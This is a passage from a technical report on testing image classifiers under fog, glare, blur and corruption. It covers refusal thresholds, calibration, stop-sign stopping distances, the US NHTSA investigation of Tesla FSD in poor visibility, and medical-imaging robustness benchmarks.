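$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answered images}}{\text{all images}}, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answered images}}$$

In this invented example, 900 of 1,000 images are clear and 100 are degraded. The classifier misclassifies 2% of the clear images and 30% of the degraded ones. A gate refuses 45 clear and 80 degraded images, regardless of whether the classifier would have got them right.

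| Invented example | Images | Errors without the gate | Refused | Answered | Expected errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 18 | 45 | 855 | 17.1 |
| Degraded | 100 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | 125 | 875 | 23.1 |

The gate lowers the error rate from 4.8% to 2.6% and coverage from 100% to 87.5%. For every 1,000 images, it prevents about 25 errors but also withholds about 100 correct answers. To reach 2.6% without refusing any images, the developer would have to cut the error rate on degraded images from 30% to about 8%.

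*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real gates with an ideal one that refuses wrong answers first. If a classifier has accuracy *a* and coverage *c*, its best possible accuracy on the images it answers is 1 when *c* is at most *a*, and *a/c* otherwise. Here *a* is 95.2% and *c* is 87.5%, so an ideal gate would leave no errors, and it would need to refuse only 48 images to do so.

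Coverage and selective error both depend on the weather. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 images are degraded on a foggy day, and the gate refuses the same share of each kind as before. Coverage drops to 50% and selective error rises to 8.7%, because the classifier still misclassifies 30% of the degraded images that pass the gate. A developer who quotes only the 2.6% selective error would mislead anyone who plans to use the system in a foggy place, so testers should report both figures for each condition.

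They should also require a minimum coverage. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assigns an infinite error rate to a system that answers nothing, so refusing everything can never pass. For the stop-sign classifier, a suitable property might be (with illustrative figures):

- *At every tested visibility between 100 and 1,000 metres, the classifier answers at least 95% of the images, and at most 2% of its answers are wrong.*
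- *At visibilities below 100 metres, it gives a wrong label for at most 1% of all images.*

The second requirement has no minimum coverage because the car may not drive in such fog, so a refusal is an acceptable result there.

A developer can choose the refusal threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. Gogulapati set aside 1,000 labelled images and used them to calculate, for each candidate threshold, an upper limit on the error rate among the images the system answered. Gogulapati then chose the threshold at which the system answered the most images while this limit stayed at or below 5%. With entropy as the score, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the labels, the system answered 84.82% of new images and got 2.05% of those wrong, compared with 7.08% when it refused none. The error rate was well below 5% because the limit allows for chance and for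 the number of thresholds tried. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five scores tested could not meet the 5% target. The guarantee holds only if later images come from the same population as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds when fog arrives.

### Whether confidence stays reliable in bad images

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) shows what can happen when developers set thresholds on clean images. Its method lists every label that passes the threshold, so an answer may contain several labels or none. The table shows results on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

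| Condition | Images with no answer | Answers that include the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, severity 3 | 6% | 90% |
| Fog, severity 3 | 14% | 73% |
| Fog, severity 5 | 26% | 49% |
| Elastic distortion, severity 5 | 16% | 32% |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 76% | 22% |

The system refuses more images as fog thickens, but the number rises far too slowly. At the highest severity of contrast change, it refuses three quarters of the images, and most of its remaining answers still don't include the right label.

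Many studies measure a related quality called calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence, and so on for every level. The usual measure sorts images into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of images in group *b* and *n* is the total.

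In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. The median calibration error was 10.2 percentage points for an ordinary network. Temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number chosen on clean images, lowered it to 7.2 points. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks, lowered it to 3.2 points. Calibration still got worse for every method as the corruption became more severe.

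Newer networks do not all follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current designs tend to be underconfident, and that their calibration error fell along with their accuracy as corruption grew. For example, if a classifier has 70% confidence and 80% accuracy on clean images, and both drop to 60% in fog, its calibration error may vanish while it makes twice as many mistakes. Confidence still carries some information about image damage. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared corrupted images with clean images of unfamiliar subtypes of known categories. When both reduced accuracy by the same amount, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on the unfamiliar subtypes.

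Calibration corrections made on clean images often fail in other fields. For satellite images under heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a calibration error of 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. Ensembles helped only partly. *CRS-Bench* (2026) found that the effect of corruption on calibration differed greatly between types of medical image. Corruption raised one model's calibration error on eye photographs by 12.8 points on average and 41.8 at worst, but the largest rise on chest X-rays was 3.8 points. A developer therefore cannot assume that a calibration result from one task will hold for another.

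Classifiers that keep adapting during use have an additional problem, because many train on their own guesses. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that adapting to one kind of noise tripled a network's calibration error. Across several networks and adaptation methods, temperature scaling left an average error of 17.4 points on the most severe ImageNet-C images. Their alternative randomly changes an image's style inside the network and bases confidence on how often the label stays the same. This reduced the error to 10.7 points.

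A gate that refuses low-confidence images works well only if the classifier gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images and assigns 80% confidence to all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, yet no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed how well the system chose which images to refuse. Ensembles improved that choice most, because averaging several networks changes how the images rank by confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between real and ideal gates still widened as the corruption became more severe.

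### When one condition defeats both the classifier and the detector

A confidence threshold is least useful when the condition that causes errors also makes them harder to detect. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models that answer questions about pictures, using 100 food photographs with four possible answers each. In moderately low light, one model was right 92% of the time, and its internal probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92. In severe low light, its accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average internal confidence fell by only 5.7 points. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value expected from chance. Temperature scaling increased the calibration error in the darkest pictures from 65.0 to 75.6 points.

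The conditions were simulated, and the models had only about 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But both models failed in the same way, and Ferdous sensibly recommends checking an image's quality before giving it to the model. A simple measure of brightness would have caught the darkest pictures.

The type of image fault can matter as much as its severity. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026) trained a network to outline tumours in simulated brain scans. They ran it 30 times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured uncertainty from the averaged predictions. The table shows how well high uncertainty identified failed outlines at severity 3.

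| Condition | AUROC for detecting failures |
|---|---|
| Contrast change | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.843 |
| Occlusion | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.252 |
| Defocus blur | 0.109 |

Values below 0.5 mean that failed outlines tended to have lower uncertainty than successful ones. The two blur results are unreliable because milder conditions caused few failures. Outlining a tumour is also a different task from classification. Even so, a developer who tested the warning only with noise and contrast would have had no reason to suspect a problem with occlusion.

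Testers also need to measure the classifier and the detector together. Suppose the classifier gets 30% of dark images wrong and the detector fails to flag 20% of them. If the two failures are independent, 6% of dark images produce an undetected error. If the detector misses only images that the classifier gets wrong, the figure is 20%, more than three times what multiplying the separate failure rates would give.

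A check that uses a different source of information reduces this overlap. A car could use a rain sensor or the camera's exposure time, and a fixed camera could check whether a landmark at a known distance is still visible. Such checks have limits. For example, a rain sensor does not help when mud covers the lens.

### What decides between the two positions

The choice depends on what happens after a refusal. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier is wrong about an image, and *q* the chance that the alternative, such as a new picture or a human check, produces an error. Let *h* be the harm of an error and *d* the cost of the refusal itself, including delay and staff time. Answering has an expected cost of *ph*, and refusing one of *d + qh*, so refusal is better when

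$$(p-q)\,h > d$$

This leads to four practical questions.

**Can the image be retaken?** If a new picture would lower the error rate from 30% to 2%, refusal is worthwhile as long as it does less than 28% of the harm of an error. A second picture taken in the same fog may not lower the error rate. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal observed that radiologists repeated scans blurred by a patient's movement, but changed the scanner's settings when a metal implant hid part of the image. Similarly, retaking an ungradable eye photograph can help if the patient blinked, but not if the lens of the eye is cloudy.

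At 50 km/h, the car in the stop-sign example takes about 2.4 seconds to travel from 60 to 26 metres from the sign, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere may need longer than that to take over. A general warning about visibility, such as Tesla's, can come earlier than a refusal to label one sign, and the car can slow down in the meantime.

Handing the decision to a person lowers *q* only if that person has better information or judgement than the classifier. A driver looking into the same glare may do no better than the camera, but a border officer can look at the traveller instead of a poor photograph.

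In the invented example, the gate prevents one error for every 3.3 degraded images it refuses, but only one for every 50 clear images. If an error is ten times as harmful as a refusal, the gate should refuse the degraded images and answer the clear ones. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal suggest sending the most uncertain quarter of outlines to a specialist. On clean scans, this raised the average overlap with the true tumour only from 0.990 to 0.994, and none of the 120 clean images in their uncertainty test had failed, so the specialist would have been checking outlines that were already good.

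If there is no time to take a second picture and nobody better able to take over, refusing an image does not remove the danger. The developer then has to make the classifier accurate in the conditions that produced the image, or prevent the system from being used in them.

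## Road vehicles

A car on a public road rarely has time to take a second picture, and fog obscures the driver's view as well as the camera's. The car can meet any weather and any road user. Signs are exposed to the weather and to passers-by, so tests should include signs covered by leaves, snow and graffiti, as well as the deliberate stickers that researchers have tried on commercial cars. The camera also moves, which blurs the picture and keeps changing the angle and size at which objects appear.

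A moving car's camera takes many pictures of each object. At 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), a camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 76 frames while the car travels from 60 to 26 metres from a sign. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of frames wrong and the software takes a majority vote over nine frames. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If the errors all come from the one sign in ten that stands behind a branch, all nine frames of that sign are wrong, so the vote is wrong for 10% of signs. Testers should therefore measure the error rate per approach to a sign as well as per frame.

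### How far away the car must recognise an object

The car has to recognise a sign while it can still stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the stopping distance as

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. The table uses a reaction time of one second and the study's example values for friction, 0.75 on dry asphalt and 0.25 on wet.

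| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 23 m |
| 48 km/h | 26 m | 51 m |
| 100 km/h | 81 m | 188 m |

The stop-sign property in the earlier sections starts at 26 metres, which is right only for a dry road. A rain test that uses the same distances could pass a car that recognises the sign 20 metres too late. Fog on a wet road is harder still, because when visibility is 100 metres, a sign 50 metres away has less than half the contrast of one 26 metres away.

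The wet figure is cautious. The study gives a friction range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, and at 0.6 the car stops in 29 metres. The developer can lower the car's speed instead of changing the classifier. At 32 km/h, the car stops in about 25 metres even with friction of 0.25.

### Properties for signs and obstacles

In the table below, a car recognises an object "in time" if the right label reaches a score of 0.75 before the car reaches its stopping distance, and stays above that score until the car stops or passes the object. The car travels at 48 km/h, and each approach begins 34 metres before the stopping distance. All the ranges and pass marks are illustrative. A real project would take them from its operational design domain and the harm each error could do.

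| Condition | Range | What the tester counts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of 100 to 1,000 m | Stop signs recognised in time | 98% at every visibility tested |
| Low sun | Sun 2° to 15° above the horizon, within 30° of the direction of travel | Vehicles ahead recognised in time | 99.5% at every sun position tested |
| Night | Dipped headlamps, roads with and without street lamps | Pedestrians recognised in time | 99.5% on each type of road |
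| Rain on the lens | Drops over 0 to 20% of the lens, wet road | Stop signs recognised in time | 98% at every coverage tested |
| Angle and distance | All positions from which the planned roads show a sign | Lowest frame accuracy in any 2° band of angles | 95% |
| Covering | Leaves, snow or dirt over 0 to 20% of the sign | Stop signs recognised in time | 98% at every coverage tested |

The pass marks for people and vehicles are higher because a map can show the car where a permanent stop sign is, but not where a pedestrian is. Higher pass marks also take more testing to check. By the rule of three, 98% needs 150 independent approaches without a failure, and 99.5% needs 600. Each row also needs a limit on false alarms, such as one needless braking in 10,000 kilometres, since a car that brakes for shadows may be hit from behind.

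Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built *CURE-TSR*, a collection of more than two million traffic sign pictures from real roads and a simulator. It includes computer-generated snow, rain, haze and dirt on the lens, each at five levels of severity. They found that the classifiers they tried lost the most accuracy under conditions that removed or displaced spatial detail, such as heavy snowfall. The levels show whether accuracy falls steadily or collapses but, like those of ImageNet-C, they do not correspond to a visibility in metres. The pictures are already cropped to the sign, so the test does not cover finding the sign in the scene.

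### Hidden and altered stop signs

The NIST study tested that whole task in CARLA, a driving simulator, with five object detectors trained on everyday photographs. A car drove towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The researchers ran 972 combinations of weather and covering, then 1,056 more that included harsher weather and altered signs. They averaged the five detectors' scores for "stop sign" and required the average to reach at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance they used for a dry road. On a clear day with nothing in the way, the detectors met this requirement easily. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun lowered the scores most.

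| Simulated approach | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the score settles above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain, cloud, fog and low sun, tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Same altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

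In the run with the tree, the score rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell again. The weather was also extreme, so this run is weak evidence about the effect of trees. The run with the ambulance took place on a clear day, so it is better evidence that a covering alone can delay recognition until it is too late to stop. The altered sign is similar evidence about the effect of tampering, because nothing else in that scene was difficult.

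The average score can fall below 0.75 even if only one of the five detectors misses the sign. The researchers counted any score under 0.20 as zero, so if four detectors gave the sign 0.9 and the fifth scored under 0.20, the average would be 0.72 and the group would fail. A car that used one of the four would still have stopped. The near-zero averages behind the ambulance are more serious, because they require all five detectors to fail.

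Agreement among the detectors was also a poor sign of safety. At 31.55 metres from the altered sign, their average was about 0.15 and they differed little. Software that warned the driver only when its detectors disagreed would have given no warning.

One run that the study describes as severe glare actually tests dusk, because it sets the sun 10° below the horizon. The score for the altered sign at the stopping distance was about 0.40, the same as in bright daylight. The study therefore provides less evidence about low sun in the driver's eyes than its text suggests. CARLA simplifies weather, leaves out the blur of a fast-moving camera, and gives fog as a percentage instead of a visibility distance.

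The researchers checked the pattern with two runs in a real car, each with a person standing in front of part of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, all five detectors gave scores near zero until the car reached its stopping distance of about 19 metres, and the average passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 miles per hour, they recognised the sign from 28 metres away, but the score fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres. It recovered at about 7 metres, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. Two runs cannot separate the effect of speed from the effect of the person's position, but they support the requirement that a label must stay stable once the car has found it.

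### Which changes disturb steering most

Many failures on the road involve more than one change. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured the combined effects of changes on networks that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each steering decision determined what the camera saw next, so small errors could build up. The simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. A run succeeded if the car completed 200 steps (nearly seven seconds at 30 frames a second) without leaving the lane, colliding or otherwise ending the run early.

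The researchers trained each network in one set of conditions, then changed one, two or three of those conditions. The table shows the average drop in success compared with the training conditions.

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Country road to city | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Cars to animals on the road | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Country road to city, and day to night | 29% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81% |

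If the city and the night reduced success independently, about 48% of it would remain after both changes (0.69 × 0.69), a drop of 52%. The measured drop was 29%, slightly less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lamps bring back some of the edges that darkness hides. A tester who had measured only the single changes would have greatly overestimated the drop here and greatly underestimated it for the summer night.

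The 81% needs some caution because summer is a change only for a network trained in spring, and the study seems to have had only one such network, trained on five recorded drives. The 31% for night is an average over more networks, several of them better trained, so some of the difference may come from the training rather than the combination of season and darkness.

In the same study, a network trained in snow kept a success rate of 98% when one condition changed, compared with 65% for a network trained in summer. When two conditions changed, the two networks performed about the same, at 49% and 50%. Testing one condition at a time would have made the snow-trained network seem almost unaffected by changes in conditions.

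Networks that used image features from large general-purpose models were much more robust. With three changes, success was 90% with BLIP-2 features and 85% with DINO features, compared with 49% for the best network trained from scratch. However, BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO took about 40 milliseconds, or just over half a metre of travel. A robustness test for a car therefore has to run at the speed of the car's hardware, because even an accurate answer is a failure if it arrives too late for the car to stop. Giving a network 16 frames instead of one lowered its average success from 57% to 49%, so extra frames help only if the software combines them well.

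These figures are for steering and cannot be used as pass marks for sign recognition, because a single raindrop on the lens may hide a distant sign but leave the edge of the road visible.

### The US investigation of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs when the view from a car's cameras deteriorates. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of that change, Tesla added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view has worsened.

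On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened preliminary investigation PE24031, described in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Four Teslas had crashed with FSD engaged after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a stage that often precedes a recall. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one, and was examining whether six more were related. The new notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The alleged defect is that the degradation detection system fails to recognise when poor visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately.

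The allegation is thus mainly about abstention. Glare can blind any camera, but the software should detect this and warn the driver while the driver can still act. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes the agency's findings that, in the crashes under review, the system did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

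Tesla was already working on an update to the detection software the day after it reported the fatal 2023 crash, according to Gizmodo's *3 million Teslas get one step closer to a recall*. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

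Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove with FSD engaged in fog or glare. The monthly mileage that the agency has since requested is not divided by weather. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's view that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so the crash count may also be too low. The crashes show that the failure can happen, but finding out how often will take the test data that the agency has requested.

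NHTSA made those requests in a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest distance at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in strength, Tesla must state the visibility or fog density for each figure. If it has no such measurements, it must provide comparable test data or explain how performance is expected to differ from that in clear air.

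A classification distance is easy to compare with a stopping distance. If a classifier needs 20% of an object's original contrast, the fog formula gives a limit of about 41 metres when visibility is 100 metres. At 48 km/h, a car can stop within that distance on a dry road but not on a wet one. However, the letter does not specify how reliable recognition has to be at the "maximum" distance. If a classifier recognised half of all objects at 80 metres and reached 98% only at 40 metres, Tesla could truthfully report either distance.

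NHTSA also requires Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and to carry out any disengagement. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres each second. The agency also asks about the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data, the warning software's missed detections and false alarms, and a 2024 change that turned one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms, since a higher threshold for warning also delays or suppresses some warnings that drivers need.

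The investigation leaves out some conditions that caused problems in the simulator studies. Its definition of reduced visibility covers conditions that the car cannot clear, but not ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlamps are expected to handle. Night was one of the two most damaging single changes for Mallak and Maalouf's steering networks, and a developer who tested only the conditions in the letter would miss its effect.

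### Tesla's position and events since July

Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which makes the driver responsible for handling bad visibility. But the letter lists a post by Elon Musk, the chief executive, saying that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and a company post saying that the system can drive in whiteouts. The agency asks whether each statement matches what the system has demonstrated.

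Musk, as quoted by Jalopnik, justified removing radar by saying that cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to do the same. Tesla has described an update that it calls direct photon counting, which NHTSA's letter treats as a possible remedy for glare. Better use of a sensor's readings could plausibly bring out faint contrast, but it cannot restore detail in pixels that sunlight has driven to their maximum.

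Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. By mid-October, it appears not to have replied publicly or issued a recall, and the case appears not to have been closed. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes the investigation as still active after a crash in California on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway and hit a police car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, in which case he would not have been awake for any warning. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on, or that poor visibility played any part.

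Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which lacks a permanently attached steering wheel and pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). That document opens a separate audit of how Tesla certified the vehicle. Tesla's guide for emergency crews includes moderate rain, fog or snow among the Cybercab's operating conditions, as UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports. Testing that claim would require defining "moderate" as a visibility in metres. Because there may be nobody in the car to warn, the pass mark would also have to require the car itself to slow down or stop when visibility falls below that distance.

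### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. Lidar does the same with pulses of laser light, usually infrared. Both measure distance directly and work in the dark, and both could help with the obstacles that FSD reportedly missed. They help much less with signs, because radar cannot detect what is printed on a sign, and lidar can detect its shape but not its colour. The main backup for a sign is a map, which may not show a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

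A second sensor adds less when the same weather impairs both. Car radar commonly uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them. Lidar uses light with a wavelength much shorter than a droplet's diameter, so fog scatters it much as it scatters visible light. Jalopnik claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is reasonable for radar but understates the effect of dense fog on lidar.

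Lidar's light also has to cross the fog twice. If fog weakens it about as much as visible light, the share that survives the trip to an object at distance *d* and back is

$$t_{\text{lidar}} = e^{-2\beta d}$$

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, 2% of a lidar's light survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, compared with 14% for light that travels only from the object to a camera. A lidar may still outperform a camera there, because it can detect a very faint pulse and use its timing to help separate the object's echo from the fog's. But the same conditions can impair both sensors. The NIST study notes that heavy rain can interfere with lidar too, and mud or ice can cover both sensors at once.

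| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Can lose large parts of the picture | Usually minor loss | No practical effect |
| Darkness | Depends on lamps | Brings its own light | No effect |
| Dense fog, smoke or dust | Severe loss | Can be severe | Little loss |
| Heavy rain | Blur and lower contrast | Weaker and false echoes | Some loss |

Two sensors that fail in the same conditions are more likely to miss the same obstacle than their overall miss rates suggest. In an invented example, heavy rain falls 5% of the time, and a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain, or 1.1% overall. Both sensors miss the same obstacle 0.2% of the time, about 17 times the 0.012% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, because most of their misses happen in heavy rain. Replacing the lidar with a radar that misses 1.1% of obstacles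 in every kind of weather would reduce the figure to 0.012%, even though the radar and the lidar have the same overall miss rate. These figures assume that the sensors' misses are independent within each kind of weather, which may be optimistic.

The same reasoning favours adding radar for obstacles. It also answers the part of Musk's argument that rests on people driving with their eyes, since people crash in fog. His point about noise is stronger, because radar can return echoes from a bridge or a metal plate in the road. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when they agree, a blinded camera can keep it from braking for an obstacle the radar has detected, even though radar was added for those conditions. Which sensor to trust depends on the weather, so a car with radar still needs a reliable test for degraded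 cameras.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla may produce better evidence on this than any public study so far. The agency asks for Tesla's reduced-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change to cameras alone, and for any comparisons between versions. It also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not prove that radar helps, and the radar in older Teslas was cruder than what a maker could install today. But tests on the same roads and in the same weather, with that radar switched on and off, would show how many of the missed vehicles it would have detected and how often it would have caused unnecessary braking.

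## Medical imaging

The images given to a medical classifier vary with the make and settings of the scanner, the dye on a tissue sample, the patient's movements, the skill of the person holding the camera and the light in the room, but not with fog or low sun. The hospital can in principle control most of these conditions, and staff can often retake a poor image. Rejecting bad images is therefore more useful in a hospital than in a moving car.

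Medical images are difficult to test because the sign of disease may be as faint as the disturbance. Missed disease and false alarms also cause different harms, so medical tests count them separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Overall accuracy can remain high even when one of these falls sharply.

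### How blur or a colour shift can remove a diagnosis

A stop sign is large and has a distinctive outline, so it survives slight blur. An early sign of diabetic eye disease is a microaneurysm, a swelling in a tiny blood vessel of the retina, which may fill only a few pixels. Suppose that the brightness of such a spot follows a bell curve of width *s* pixels, and that a badly focused camera spreads each point of light over a bell curve of width *σ*. The share of the spot's peak contrast that remains is

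$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

When *σ* is 3 pixels, a spot with *s* = 2 keeps 31% of its contrast, while one with *s* = 20 keeps 98%. If the smaller spot was originally four times as strong as the sensor's noise, it is now barely stronger than the noise.

Shrinking an image can also hide small lesions. If software reduces a photograph of 13 millimetres of retina to the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel covers 58 micrometres, which is more than the width of a 50-micrometre microaneurysm.

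A stop sign that looks pink or orange can still be recognised by its shape and letters, but pathologists dye tissue so that colour will show them the cells. The usual dyes turn the nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Tumour cells often have larger and darker nuclei than healthy cells, but a heavier dose of dye darkens healthy nuclei too. In eye photographs, colour helps to distinguish red spots of blood from yellow deposits of fat.

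The upper end of a test range should therefore depend on whether specialists can still make the diagnosis. An experiment like that of Hu and colleagues would need eye doctors instead of ordinary participants.

### Corruptions chosen for each kind of image

ImageNet-C includes falling snow, which doesn't appear in microscope images, but leaves out air bubbles under a glass slide. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) therefore uses a separate set of corruptions for each of 12 public datasets, which cover nine kinds of medical imaging. Pictures of tissue and blood cells get air bubbles and deposits of dye. Skin photographs get printed characters and dark corners like those a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) leaves. Eye photographs are darkened but never brightened. As in ImageNet-C, each corruption has five levels of severity.

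The researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each category, so that good results on a large healthy category would not obscure failures on a rare disease. They compared errors with AlexNet's, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did. The table shows averages over all 12 datasets.

| Network | Clean images (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Error relative to AlexNet (%) |
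|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 131.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 114.8 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 93.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 76.3 |

ResNet50 clearly beat AlexNet on ImageNet-C but did worse on the medical images, so a developer cannot rely on scores from everyday photographs to choose a medical network. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the size of the training sets, the smallest of which has only 546 images. Corruption lowered the score of ViT-B/16, a transformer, by 7 points and that of ResNet50 by 19.

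They also trained a smaller network, ResNet18, on images with the same corruptions as the test. This raised its average AUROC on corrupted images by 9.2 points, from 84.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. When they excluded the whole family of tested corruptions from training, the gain was 4.0 points, hardly more than the 3.9 from RandAugment, a general method that uses no medical knowledge. Most of the apparent advantage came from training on images that resembled the test images, as is often the case with ImageNet-C.

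Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, criticise MedMNIST-C for its low-resolution images and for using different corruptions on different kinds of image. Their test, MediMeta-C, applies the same seven corruptions at five severities to five datasets, giving 175 test sets. They ran it on five models that match images with text: the general model CLIP, three related medical models, and their own RobustMedCLIP, which they tuned on 10% of the clean training images. The table compares RobustMedCLIP with whichever of the other four did best on clean images.

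| Kind of image (categories) | Best other model, clean (%) | Same model, corrupted (%) | RobustMedCLIP, clean (%) | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8) | 17.8 | 18.4 | 80.1 | 42.7 |
| Breast X-rays (2) | 54.0 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 60.6 |
| Chest X-rays (3) | 41.0 | 38.7 | 60.9 | 50.8 |
| Eye photographs (2) | 78.9 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| Retinal depth scans (4) | 36.7 | 29.3 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

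Imam and colleagues conclude that existing medical models deteriorate severely under corruption, but most of these models had low accuracy even on clean images. Random guessing among eight kinds of blood cell would give 12.5% accuracy. Three of the models scored exactly 37.5% on clean chest X-rays, and one of them, BioMedCLIP, got the same score under four of the corruptions. A model that gave every image the same label would produce that pattern.

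Corruption barely changed accuracy on eye photographs, probably because BioMedCLIP and UniMedCLIP each gave nearly every picture a single label, corrupted or not. They scored 20.9% and 78.9% on the clean photographs, which add up to almost exactly 100%, as expected if the two models favored opposite labels. The researchers instead suggest that the anatomy softens the effect of distortion. RobustMedCLIP's results on blood cells are more informative because it had learned to tell the cells apart, and corruption reduced its accuracy by nearly half.

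### Tissue slides

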